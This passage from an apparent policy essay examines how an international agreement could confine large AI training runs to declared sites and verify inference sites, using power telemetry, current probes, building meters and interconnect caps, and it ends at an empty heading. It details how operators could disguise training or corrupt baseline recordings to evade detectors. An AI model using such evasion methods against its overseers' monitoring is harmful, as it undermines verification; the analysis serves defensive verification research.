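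Dodge and Hochberg's objection to counting models is persuasive, but a declared-site rule would mostly count chips and data centres. They say that computing time and electricity are not suitable for inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy requires the United States to know where chips go and who uses them. They acknowledge that current enforcement is poor, citing three men charged with fraud in Singapore in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. This evidence weakens the case for export controls as well as the case for a treaty.

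Daley raises the more serious difficulty that inspectors who check a run may also learn how a laboratory organises its work and how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. The inspected state will try to restrict what they see, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. Missile inspections carried this risk too, but a test range had fewer secrets unrelated to missiles.

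Daley finds the comparison with arms control useful for method but not for strategy. In 1972 each superpower could already destroy the other, and a few more missiles would not have changed that. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to let a rival watch its training runs.

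## What a rule on declared training sites would say

Most written proposals for an international AI agreement would control chips, training runs or both, but few distinguish training sites from inference sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven of the proposals would put inspectors in data centres, seven would keep a register of chip locations, and four would require an authority's approval before training begins. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. None of the categories covers a list of places reserved for training.

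### A draft treaty with thresholds

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes the first large run on text, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its rules depend on the size of the run.

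| Computation in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Banned |

Post-training normally means training after a model's first large run. The draft also applies the term to any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Nobody can take back the published parameters, but governments could still stop people from substantially changing those models.

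The draft's ceiling is low enough that it would have banned the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A developer could not get under a threshold by changing the number format, because the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Before a training run in the monitored band, a government must report the training code and the expected amount of computation, and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. This is stricter than the missile treaties, which required notice of flight tests but not a rival's permission.

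A related version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It has an international agency approve training runs. A run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. The agency would also keep the details of lawful runs confidential, whereas Scher and colleagues would have their technical body share everything with the US and Chinese governments. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less restrictive treaty, with audits and strict oversight for development above a threshold. Under a rule like that, the obligations apply wherever the run takes place.

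MIRI's location rule applies to chips and requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that its government has declared. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers reach the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Chips in different buildings also count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.

Governments would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, chip types, quantities and interconnects. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice and get approval before transferring any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. A similar rule for radars would have prevented much of the argument between the United States and the Soviet Union over the radar parts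 at Gomel.

### Inference under supervision

A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned, but its owner would be monitored even when running an old model there. Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at every declared facility. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If the technical body cannot rule out prohibited training, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

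The draft permits inference but keeps it under oversight. Doubt counts against the owner, who may lose the use of the chips without having broken any rule.

Scher and colleagues did not try to police what people used inference for. In 2025 they judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, and they thought it far easier to check whether someone was creating a new model than whether an existing one was being used for dangerous work. The leading laboratories now use models for a growing share of their research, so the first reason has weakened.

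An appendix to the draft describes stages governments might take towards the full agreement, and the second stage is closer to a test-range rule than the full agreement is. Once a year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the locations and capacity of their data centres. They would also announce major training runs in advance. A range-style rule would also restrict those runs to certain sites.

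### Data centres far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies more on threats than on treaties. It expects the threat of sabotage to deter the United States and China from seeking dominance through AI. Each would threaten the other's projects, first with espionage and cyberattacks and, at worst, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also cites the ABM Treaty, but for keeping the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation, and it calls for similar understandings that neither the United States nor China will fortify its data centres.

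"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large data centres in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to limit the damage if deterrence fails. It also recommends that rivals open their data centres to inspection, so that nobody attacks one that is only answering customers' questions. The model for this is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

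Scher and colleagues considered requiring data centres to be far from cities but did not include the requirement. They argue that governments could probably shut down an offending data centre without much harm to its neighbours, and that many data centres are already near cities. They care more about access, and suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. But they accept that some sites may eventually have to move away from population centres, so their objection to a distance requirement is partly about timing.

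A range-style rule could require only training sites to be far from cities and let inference sites stay in them. That would protect the cities only if a rival could tell the two kinds of site apart, because a government that suspected secret training at an inference site would have the same reason to attack it as to attack a training site.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments are unlikely to make this distinction both accurately and in time. In one example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Their mistake leads to plans for sabotage. This criticism is serious for deterrence but applies less to a treaty, which could give the analysts registers and inspectors as well as satellite pictures.

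Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that an AI system could do some of the inspecting. It would examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilising new model. In principle, this would protect trade secrets that a human inspector might remember or pass on. They called the idea speculative, and AI Frontiers objected that the tools did not yet exist. Even with capable tools, each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system or the records it examined.

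### One facility for everyone

The strictest location rule would allow the largest training runs at only one site. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a joint international facility with the exclusive right to train models above a compute threshold. They suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and cut off from the internet, and members would share the benefits of its research.

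This proposal is closer to the single small plant for nerve agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention than to a missile range. It would remove the objection to declared sites that a government will not let its rival watch its best laboratory at work, because neither would have its own frontier laboratory. As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be harder to secure and control.

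Confining large training runs to a single site does not make other sites easier to check. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted governments to order cloud companies to block large runs, and thought this would need no new domestic monitoring because the companies already track the size of customers' runs. This could work against a customer who breaks the rules, but it offers much less assurance against a government that wants the run to happen or a company that trains its own models on its own chips. Hausenloy and colleagues left the signatories to verify one another's enforcement, and did not discuss whether a worldwide moratorium was politically possible.

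Governments might find it easier to share a facility with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and governments that could bring frontier training runs together at highly secured facilities. Only countries that complied with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The partnership would reduce the number of training sites on the US side, but it would not by itself assure China about what happened at those that remained.

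Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a national project to build superintelligence could provoke the attack it was meant to make unnecessary. In their example, the United States gathers its chips and researchers in a desert compound. Satellites would easily find the compound, and China would not wait passively for the result. A rival would already know where such a site was before it was declared, so any reassurance would have to come from limits on the work done there.

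### What sixteen chips can do, and what a hundred thousand can

MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters follows from its training thresholds. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. At 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, it therefore achieves about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and sixteen of them achieve:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.582 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

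The time to each threshold is then:

10²² ÷ (1.582 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.582 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored band in about a week, but would need much longer to reach the ban. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in two years the same chips could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 81 days.

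The second sum concerns a lawful inference site. Suppose that a company serves its customers from 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that its government orders it to stop and train a model instead. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.53 million seconds, or 29 days

The fleet of 100,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Its owner could keep serving customers and still reach the limit in 29 days by using 1,000 of the chips. These figures assume an interconnect fast enough for training, which the builders of an inference site could deliberately leave out.

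Most of the checking under a declared-site rule would therefore have to happen at sites where training is forbidden. Inspectors at a training site need only measure the training they expect to find, but at an inference site they must establish that no training is happening at any hour, even on a small fraction of the chips. START I required more openness at test ranges than at other sites, whereas most inspectors under an AI agreement would have to go to companies that may never train a large model.

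The rule would need full coverage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use work only on monitored chips and cannot prevent training in secret data centres. Finding those centres is a separate task that gets harder as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect supervision inside declared facilities to remain more effective, because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut the power as a last resort, though the cost rises as more sites come under the rule.

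### Clauses for a range-style rule

A rule modelled on the test ranges could take many of its mechanisms from MIRI's draft without adopting the draft's ban. Its main clauses might read as follows, with example figures.

1. **Training sites.** Each party lists its declared training sites, with their boundaries, chips and interconnects. It permits no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere else.
2. **Cap.** A party's training sites together hold no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.
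3. **Definition.** A training run is any computation that changes a model's parameters in order to improve it. All such computation on one model counts towards the threshold, wherever and whenever it takes place.
4. **Inference sites.** Each party also registers every other cluster above a set size and accepts monitoring that can detect training there.
5. **Notice.** A party announces a new training site 30 days before chips arrive, and announces each run above the threshold before it starts.
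6. **Disputes.** A standing commission meets in private to hear complaints and revise the definitions. A party answers a complaint within five days.

The threshold in the first clause largely determines how many inference sites need monitoring. MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 chips because they need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²⁵, a cluster of 160 chips would also need two years, so the parties could leave many more small sites without monitoring. But developers could then train more capable models without any foreign government knowing.

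The cap applies to hardware because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's code. It also limits training indirectly, since 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, however the developer divides that among models. The parties would have to revise the cap as algorithms improved. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

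The third clause has to count successive runs together because MIRI's limits apply to each run separately. Otherwise, a developer could improve an old model through a series of post-training runs, each just below 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's inspectors would see most of these runs and could refuse them, but nobody could refuse them under a range-style rule.

The clause requires 30 days' advance notice of a new site, following the START I model. If it instead copied the 1978 rule for ABM ranges and allowed notice up to 30 days after the chips began running, a party could finish a 29-day training run before it had to announce the site.

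Disputes also need to be handled quickly. The Standing Consultative Commission took three years to settle the status of Kamchatka, and the delay did no harm. MIRI's draft gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Neither country could be found in breach without its own agreement, which was also true in practice of the old commission, so the procedure could quickly establish that the two sides disagree but could not make either of them stop a training run.

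The parties would also need terms for ending or leaving the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties including the ABM Treaty and START and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly covered how one state could leave. For a limit on training computation, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to catch up, and the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build.

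A party with a large inference fleet would already have the hardware for training, so it could begin on the day its withdrawal took effect and finish a month later. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by requiring twelve months' notice and making the departing state surrender or disable all its covered clusters. Neither the United States nor China is likely to sign that. A notice period alone would at least give the other side time to prepare its own inference fleet for training.

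## Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

Inspectors at an inference site would have to check that nobody was training a large model there, but the owner would not want them to read the code, which contains trade secrets. They could instead use workload classification, which means inferring what the chips are doing from signals such as power draw, temperature and memory use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) predicted that classifying workloads as training or inference would be difficult if a state was trying to defeat it, but feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) still rated the method as ready only for cooperative operators, and found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Four studies appeared over the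 next seven months, and all of them included training that the researchers had tried to disguise.

### Two patterns of power use

A large training run keeps thousands of chips synchronized. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the data, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange gradients over the interconnect, and their power draw falls because most of their arithmetic circuits are idle. They finish the training step by updating the parameters, which also draws less power than the two passes because the chips spend most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory.

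*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the power draw of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, and the drop takes milliseconds.

The workload in inference depends on when requests arrive. The model first processes a user's whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy computation, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage that depends more on memory speed. Servers process many users' requests together and add or remove some at every step, so the power draw of a busy service fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

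The training cycle often takes about a second, but it can take much longer. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured power swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. In a recording that Jensen and colleagues used, the deepest drops came about 22 seconds apart. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the pattern on a small scale, where the power draw of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model rises and falls together in a square wave.

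A single reading is much less informative. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 kinds of non-training work on one type of chip and found that 101 had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training. A detector therefore has to track how the signals change over time.

Inspectors cannot settle the question by adding up a site's electricity use either, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values in the calculation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation on Nvidia's A100 chips could not be ruled out using a trustworthy power meter. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because chips work faster in less precise number formats. With the strictest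 extra checks, which included running the declared work again, it fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

Even that would leave room for a large training run. At full rated speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform this much computation in 30 days:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the A100 result held for its chips, the amount that the meter could not rule out would be:

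2.6 × 10²⁶ × 0.059 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would therefore need to recognise the pattern of training as well as measure total energy.

### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-centre chip. The runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific computing and video processing. The researchers had disguised the training in 421 of the runs.

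They turned each stretch of readings into 166 statistics, such as how regularly the power rose and fell, and used these to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, the program was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed about 1 per cent of the training and raised a false alarm on about 3 per cent of everything else. When nobody disguised the work, its accuracy stayed above 99 per cent even on chip models absent from its training data. Inspectors would need this because data-centre owners keep buying new chips.

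A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 half-minutes, so a chip that did nothing but inference would set off dozens of false alarms:

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88 a day

Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught every further use of that disguise. Without such examples, it caught 92 per cent of disguised training on average, but only 59 per cent for one disguise. In two other cases, the evader knew how the previous version of the classifier worked, and the classifier caught 43 and 87 per cent. A verifier would therefore want to keep its classifier secret, which would be awkward under a treaty because a government accused of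 secret training would ask what had triggered the alarm.

The classifier did better when several chips worked together, because the data they exchanged gave it more evidence. On servers with up to eight chips, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training, even without examples of the disguise. This is encouraging, because a frontier run uses thousands of chips. But Rahman and Tajdari did not test several servers together, or a service answering many users at once, which is the normal work of an inference site.

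### A probe on the power cable

A dishonest operator could falsify the chip's counters, because the operator's own software reports them. An external sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing, and another 680 of disguised training.

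The detector sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for language models that were new to it. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp reported the cost, the disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. A frontier run that normally took 29 days would take between 40 and 94 if it slowed by as much. For three of the four disguises, a detector that had learned from the others caught the disguised training at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule that checked for the brief drop in power during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might work less well against a new one.

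They recorded inference only while the models were reading prompts, not generating answers. Later tests suggest that such differences matter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two versions of their detector to new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguised workloads mistook all of the prompt reading for training. The version trained without them made this mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but it missed one hidden training run completely. Accuracy of 97 per cent on one set of recordings is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a detector will be at a site with different software and customers.

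### A meter for the whole building

A site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes, so a meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper. Its readings would be harder to interpret, though, because it would measure every job at once. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in simulated readings from such a meter. One large job, either training or inference, took up 90 per cent of the simulated load, and small training jobs made up the rest.

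The training rhythm drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes:

1. Split five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 different frequencies, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
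3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies while changing frequency as little as possible.

The path's score is:

(total strength along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

If the strengths add up to 54 and the path moves ten steps, the score is (54 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.2. Simulated inference scored above 0.91 only 1 per cent of the time, so the detector would classify this as training.

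At that false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training at every level of rhythm drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent when there was no drift and 59 per cent when there was slight drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out, and detection falls to about a third. An ordinary billing meter that records consumption every fifteen minutes would be useless for this purpose.

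Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95 per cent of the training in 43 of them. The strongest disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid the training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. When they combined evidence over a day and accepted a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per day, they caught 44 per cent of the disguised runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent by the end of the day.

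A month of monitoring would not necessarily catch the other 13 per cent, because nearly all of those runs gave such weak evidence that the test would have missed them however long it continued. But in small experiments with a real model, training with this disguise took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Another disguise took 267 per cent more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. If the lower figure held for frontier models, a 29-day run would take 56 days on the same chips. That delay would deter a company racing its competitors, but a government that badly wanted the model could probably accept it.

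The detector searched only for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long, so it would have missed the 22-second pattern in the recording that Jensen and colleagues used. The search could include slower cycles, but each frame would then have to cover more time.

Data-centre owners may also remove the signal for innocent reasons. Rapid swings of tens of megawatts can damage generators and transformers, and Jensen and colleagues report that some new data centres have failed to get approval because of these swings. They built a prototype power supply that uses batteries and filters to smooth the load of a rack of servers.

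If a site uses batteries to smooth its power draw, a verifier could detect the rhythm of training by metering the batteries, because they must charge and discharge in time with it. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs meters there too. An AI agreement could protect this signal, much as START I protected missile telemetry, by letting owners smooth their power only if the other side could measure it between the chips and the smoothing equipment.

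Innocent work can also resemble training. In further simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tested a repetitive non-AI program, an oscillation in power-control equipment and a stream of user requests at regular intervals. Their detectors classified each as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A company that processes large batches of documents overnight might therefore set off an alarm every night.

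### Comparing a chip with its own record

In Kimpson's method, the operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's current while it does that work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. The verifier does not need to recognise training or collect examples of disguised training. An operator who wants to hide training has to imitate the declared work rather than merely avoid the signs of training.

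The declared work in the test was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, all on one H200 with a small language model. The monitor checked five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows failed the check. Kimpson hid 188 short training episodes, the shortest about five seconds long, among the declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, but 47 began while an alarm was already on.

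It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and generated text for only 0.475 hours, or about 29 minutes. No false alarms in such a short time is weak evidence. A monitor with an average of *r* false alarms an hour has a chance of e^(−0.475*r*) of producing none. This chance falls to 5 per cent when:

*r* = 3 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 6.3 an hour

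At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore cannot rule out about 150 false alarms a day on a busy chip.

The method also depends entirely on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which any inspector would notice. Other faults produced no warning. The verifier uses some recordings to fit the monitor to declared work and others to set the alarm threshold. In one test, idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it never raised an alarm on declared work. Training during the recording could have the same effect, so an operator might cause this failure deliberately. An inspector could also cause it by mistake.

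A verifier can look for such a fault by running known training on the chip. In Kimpson's tests, the working monitor flagged all of the known training and the blind one flagged 0.17 per cent. But a monitor can pass this check and still miss a disguised training run, as happened with some corrupted recordings. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several days, because a monitor that relied on one day's recording raised false alarms on 29 per cent of the text generation from other days.

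Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty when they verify warheads by comparing each one with a template taken from a genuine warhead, because they must first establish that the template is authentic. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor would show only that the chip had done undeclared work. That would give inspectors grounds to investigate, as an anomaly does under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. Like the definition of "tested in an ABM mode", the alarm would concern an observable event and not the operator's intentions.

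### Who controls the sensor

Every method assumes that somebody has protected the sensor.

| Place of the sensor | How an operator might defeat it | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Report false readings, or repeat old ones | Tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and secure monitoring software |
| On the chip's power cable | Interfere with the probe | Access to the servers and probably a continuous presence |
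| On the power supply of a rack or building | Interfere with the meter, or install equipment behind it that hides the signal | A sealed meter and knowledge of everything between it and the chips |

The counters are the cheapest source because they already exist, but they require the most trust. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the operator cannot change the readings, and the hardware to guarantee this does not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that comparable protections on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. China would also have to trust counters designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust those on Chinese chips.

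A probe bypasses the chip's software, but the verifier has to install it inside someone else's server. The owner may reasonably object that the probe could reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used electromagnetic and other physical signals to recover the design of AI models. Limiting how often the probe takes readings might help. Their detector was still about 95 per cent accurate when it used only one reading in 256, so an agreement could probably allow a slow probe and forbid a fast one.

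A meter outside the building would reveal the least about the owner's business. The verifier could own and seal it, as long as the site had no other power supply. But the operator would control everything behind the meter, including the batteries.

Combining sensors would make cheating harder. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's counters with a power meter at the wall socket. Several methods of disguising training made the computer's main processor work much harder, which increased the power draw at the wall but did not appear in the chip's counters. To hide training from both sensors, someone would have had to disguise that extra work too.

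Ansari argues that governments should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for equipment that nobody can tamper with. This is a sensible standard for an inference site, where a broken seal would justify an inspection. It would protect less if the operator could finish a training run before anyone examined the seal.

### False alarms across 500 sites

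A low false-alarm rate can still create a lot of work. Suppose that an agreement covers 500 inference sites and that the verifier tests each of them once a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent:

500 sites × 365 days × 0.001 ≈ 180 false alarms a year

Under a quota like START I's fifteen data update inspections a year, inspectors could not visit every site that set off an alarm. If one of the 500 sites began a secret training run, its first alarm would be one among about 180. To keep false alarms to fifteen a year, the verifier would need a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.008 per cent per site.

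The true number might also be higher than 180. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, 3 of 2,000 innocent days set off an alarm, which would mean about 270 false alarms a year at 500 sites. The sample was small, so the margin of error on that figure runs from roughly 90 to 800.

Waiting for a second alarm would help a great deal if the errors were random. The chance of two false alarms in a row at the same site would be 0.001 × 0.001, and the expected number across all the sites would be:

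500 × 365 × 0.001² ≈ 0.18 a year, or one every five and a half years

The extra day would matter little against a training run that lasts a month. But some errors would be systematic. A company whose ordinary work has a regular rhythm could set off the alarm every day, and a second test of the same kind would repeat the mistake. The verifier would need different evidence, such as a declaration of the work and a repeat run to confirm it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's harmless rhythms but warn that an operator who knew the list could disguise training as one of them.

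A higher threshold for training would also reduce the number of alarms. If it let the parties exempt 400 of the 500 sites, the same test would produce about 36 false alarms a year.

### No test on a large cluster

Nobody has published a test of these methods on a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and so did Kimpson. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated readings in their study of facility power because companies keep such measurements private. They based the training simulation on published measurements, but they had to design the inference simulation themselves and did not check it against recordings from a real service.

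On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent. The swings should be much larger in a synchronised cluster because its chips have to wait for one another. That would make training easier to detect, but smoothing equipment and thousands of other jobs might hide the swings.

Companies can record the power use of a very large site in detail. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) present such measurements for a Meta site with 83,000 chips in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, but they collected the data to manage the electricity supply and did not test whether an outsider could tell what work the chips were doing. A proper test would record the same site during training, while answering customer requests, during overnight batch work and during mixtures of these, with the power-smoothing equipment both on and off. Researchers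 who had not seen the schedule would then try to identify the work done in each period. Publicly funded clusters could go first, since they have fewer trade secrets to protect.

The tests also need to cover more kinds of hardware. All four studies used or modelled Nvidia chips, whereas Google trains on its own processors and Chinese companies increasingly use Huawei's. Reinforcement learning is another gap, because it mixes training with large amounts of inference.

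Even if detection of training improved, inspectors could not be sure that a run was lawful, because inference sites may lawfully carry out small training runs and none of the four detectors can determine whether a run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The parties could require owners to declare every small run, or ban all training at inference sites, which would force companies to move even minor fine-tuning jobs elsewhere. They could also limit the interconnect at these sites so that a large run would be impractical.

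## Building inference sites that cannot train at scale

A speed limit on the links between servers would prevent large training runs by making them take too long to be worth starting, even if no inspector was watching. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on reaction vessels works in a similar way. The power meters and probes of the previous section can only detect training, so somebody would still have to investigate and persuade the owner to stop.

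### What servers exchange during training

Chips exchange gradients because developers train many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and with different text. The copies have to average their gradients at each step, or they would drift apart into separate models. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model. Copies that only run inference have nothing to average, and their prompts and answers contain very little data.

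Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes up:

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes

If a training step lasts ten seconds, and each copy of the model sends one gradient and receives another, the traffic is roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. An inference server with 72 chips might handle 720,000 tokens per second, which at two bytes per token is 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

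Suppose that an agreement capped the link at one megabyte per second in each direction. A single exchange of gradients would then take:

1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1.34 × 10⁶ seconds, or 15.5 days

A run of 100,000 steps would last more than 4,000 years.

A developer could try to avoid exchanging gradients by dividing one model among the groups, so that each group holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Scher and Thiergart worked out how fast this could go under a stricter cap of 125 kilobytes per second, for a model that passes on 5,000 numbers of 16 bits for each token:

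(125,000 × 8) ÷ (5,000 × 16) = 12.5 tokens per second

Compressing the numbers a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at about 2.6 million tokens per second.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two rented servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Aaron Scher, who helped develop the original proposal, supervised the work. Training two small language models used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text inference used about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. Video generation needed less bandwidth than image generation because the chips spent longer computing each clip.

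The gap is very wide, but the servers were not busy, receiving only one text or image request every two seconds. If traffic grew in proportion, a service that produced one large image a second would exceed a cap of one megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest adjusting the limit to the kind of work a site does. Scher and Thiergart considered restricting many chips to text and supervising the rest more closely. Companies that sell images would object to that.

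The experiment also tested detection more than prevention. The monitoring software raised an alarm when traffic was too high, but the published results do not include a training run on a network slowed to the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering firm, has built a prototype that limits traffic using separate network processors.

A dishonest operator could falsify their own monitor's readings, just as they could falsify those of the counters on the chips. The tested monitor took a sample only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection. The tests also did not include reinforcement learning or fine-tuning methods that change only a small share of the parameters, both of which may need much less traffic.

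### Training with less communication

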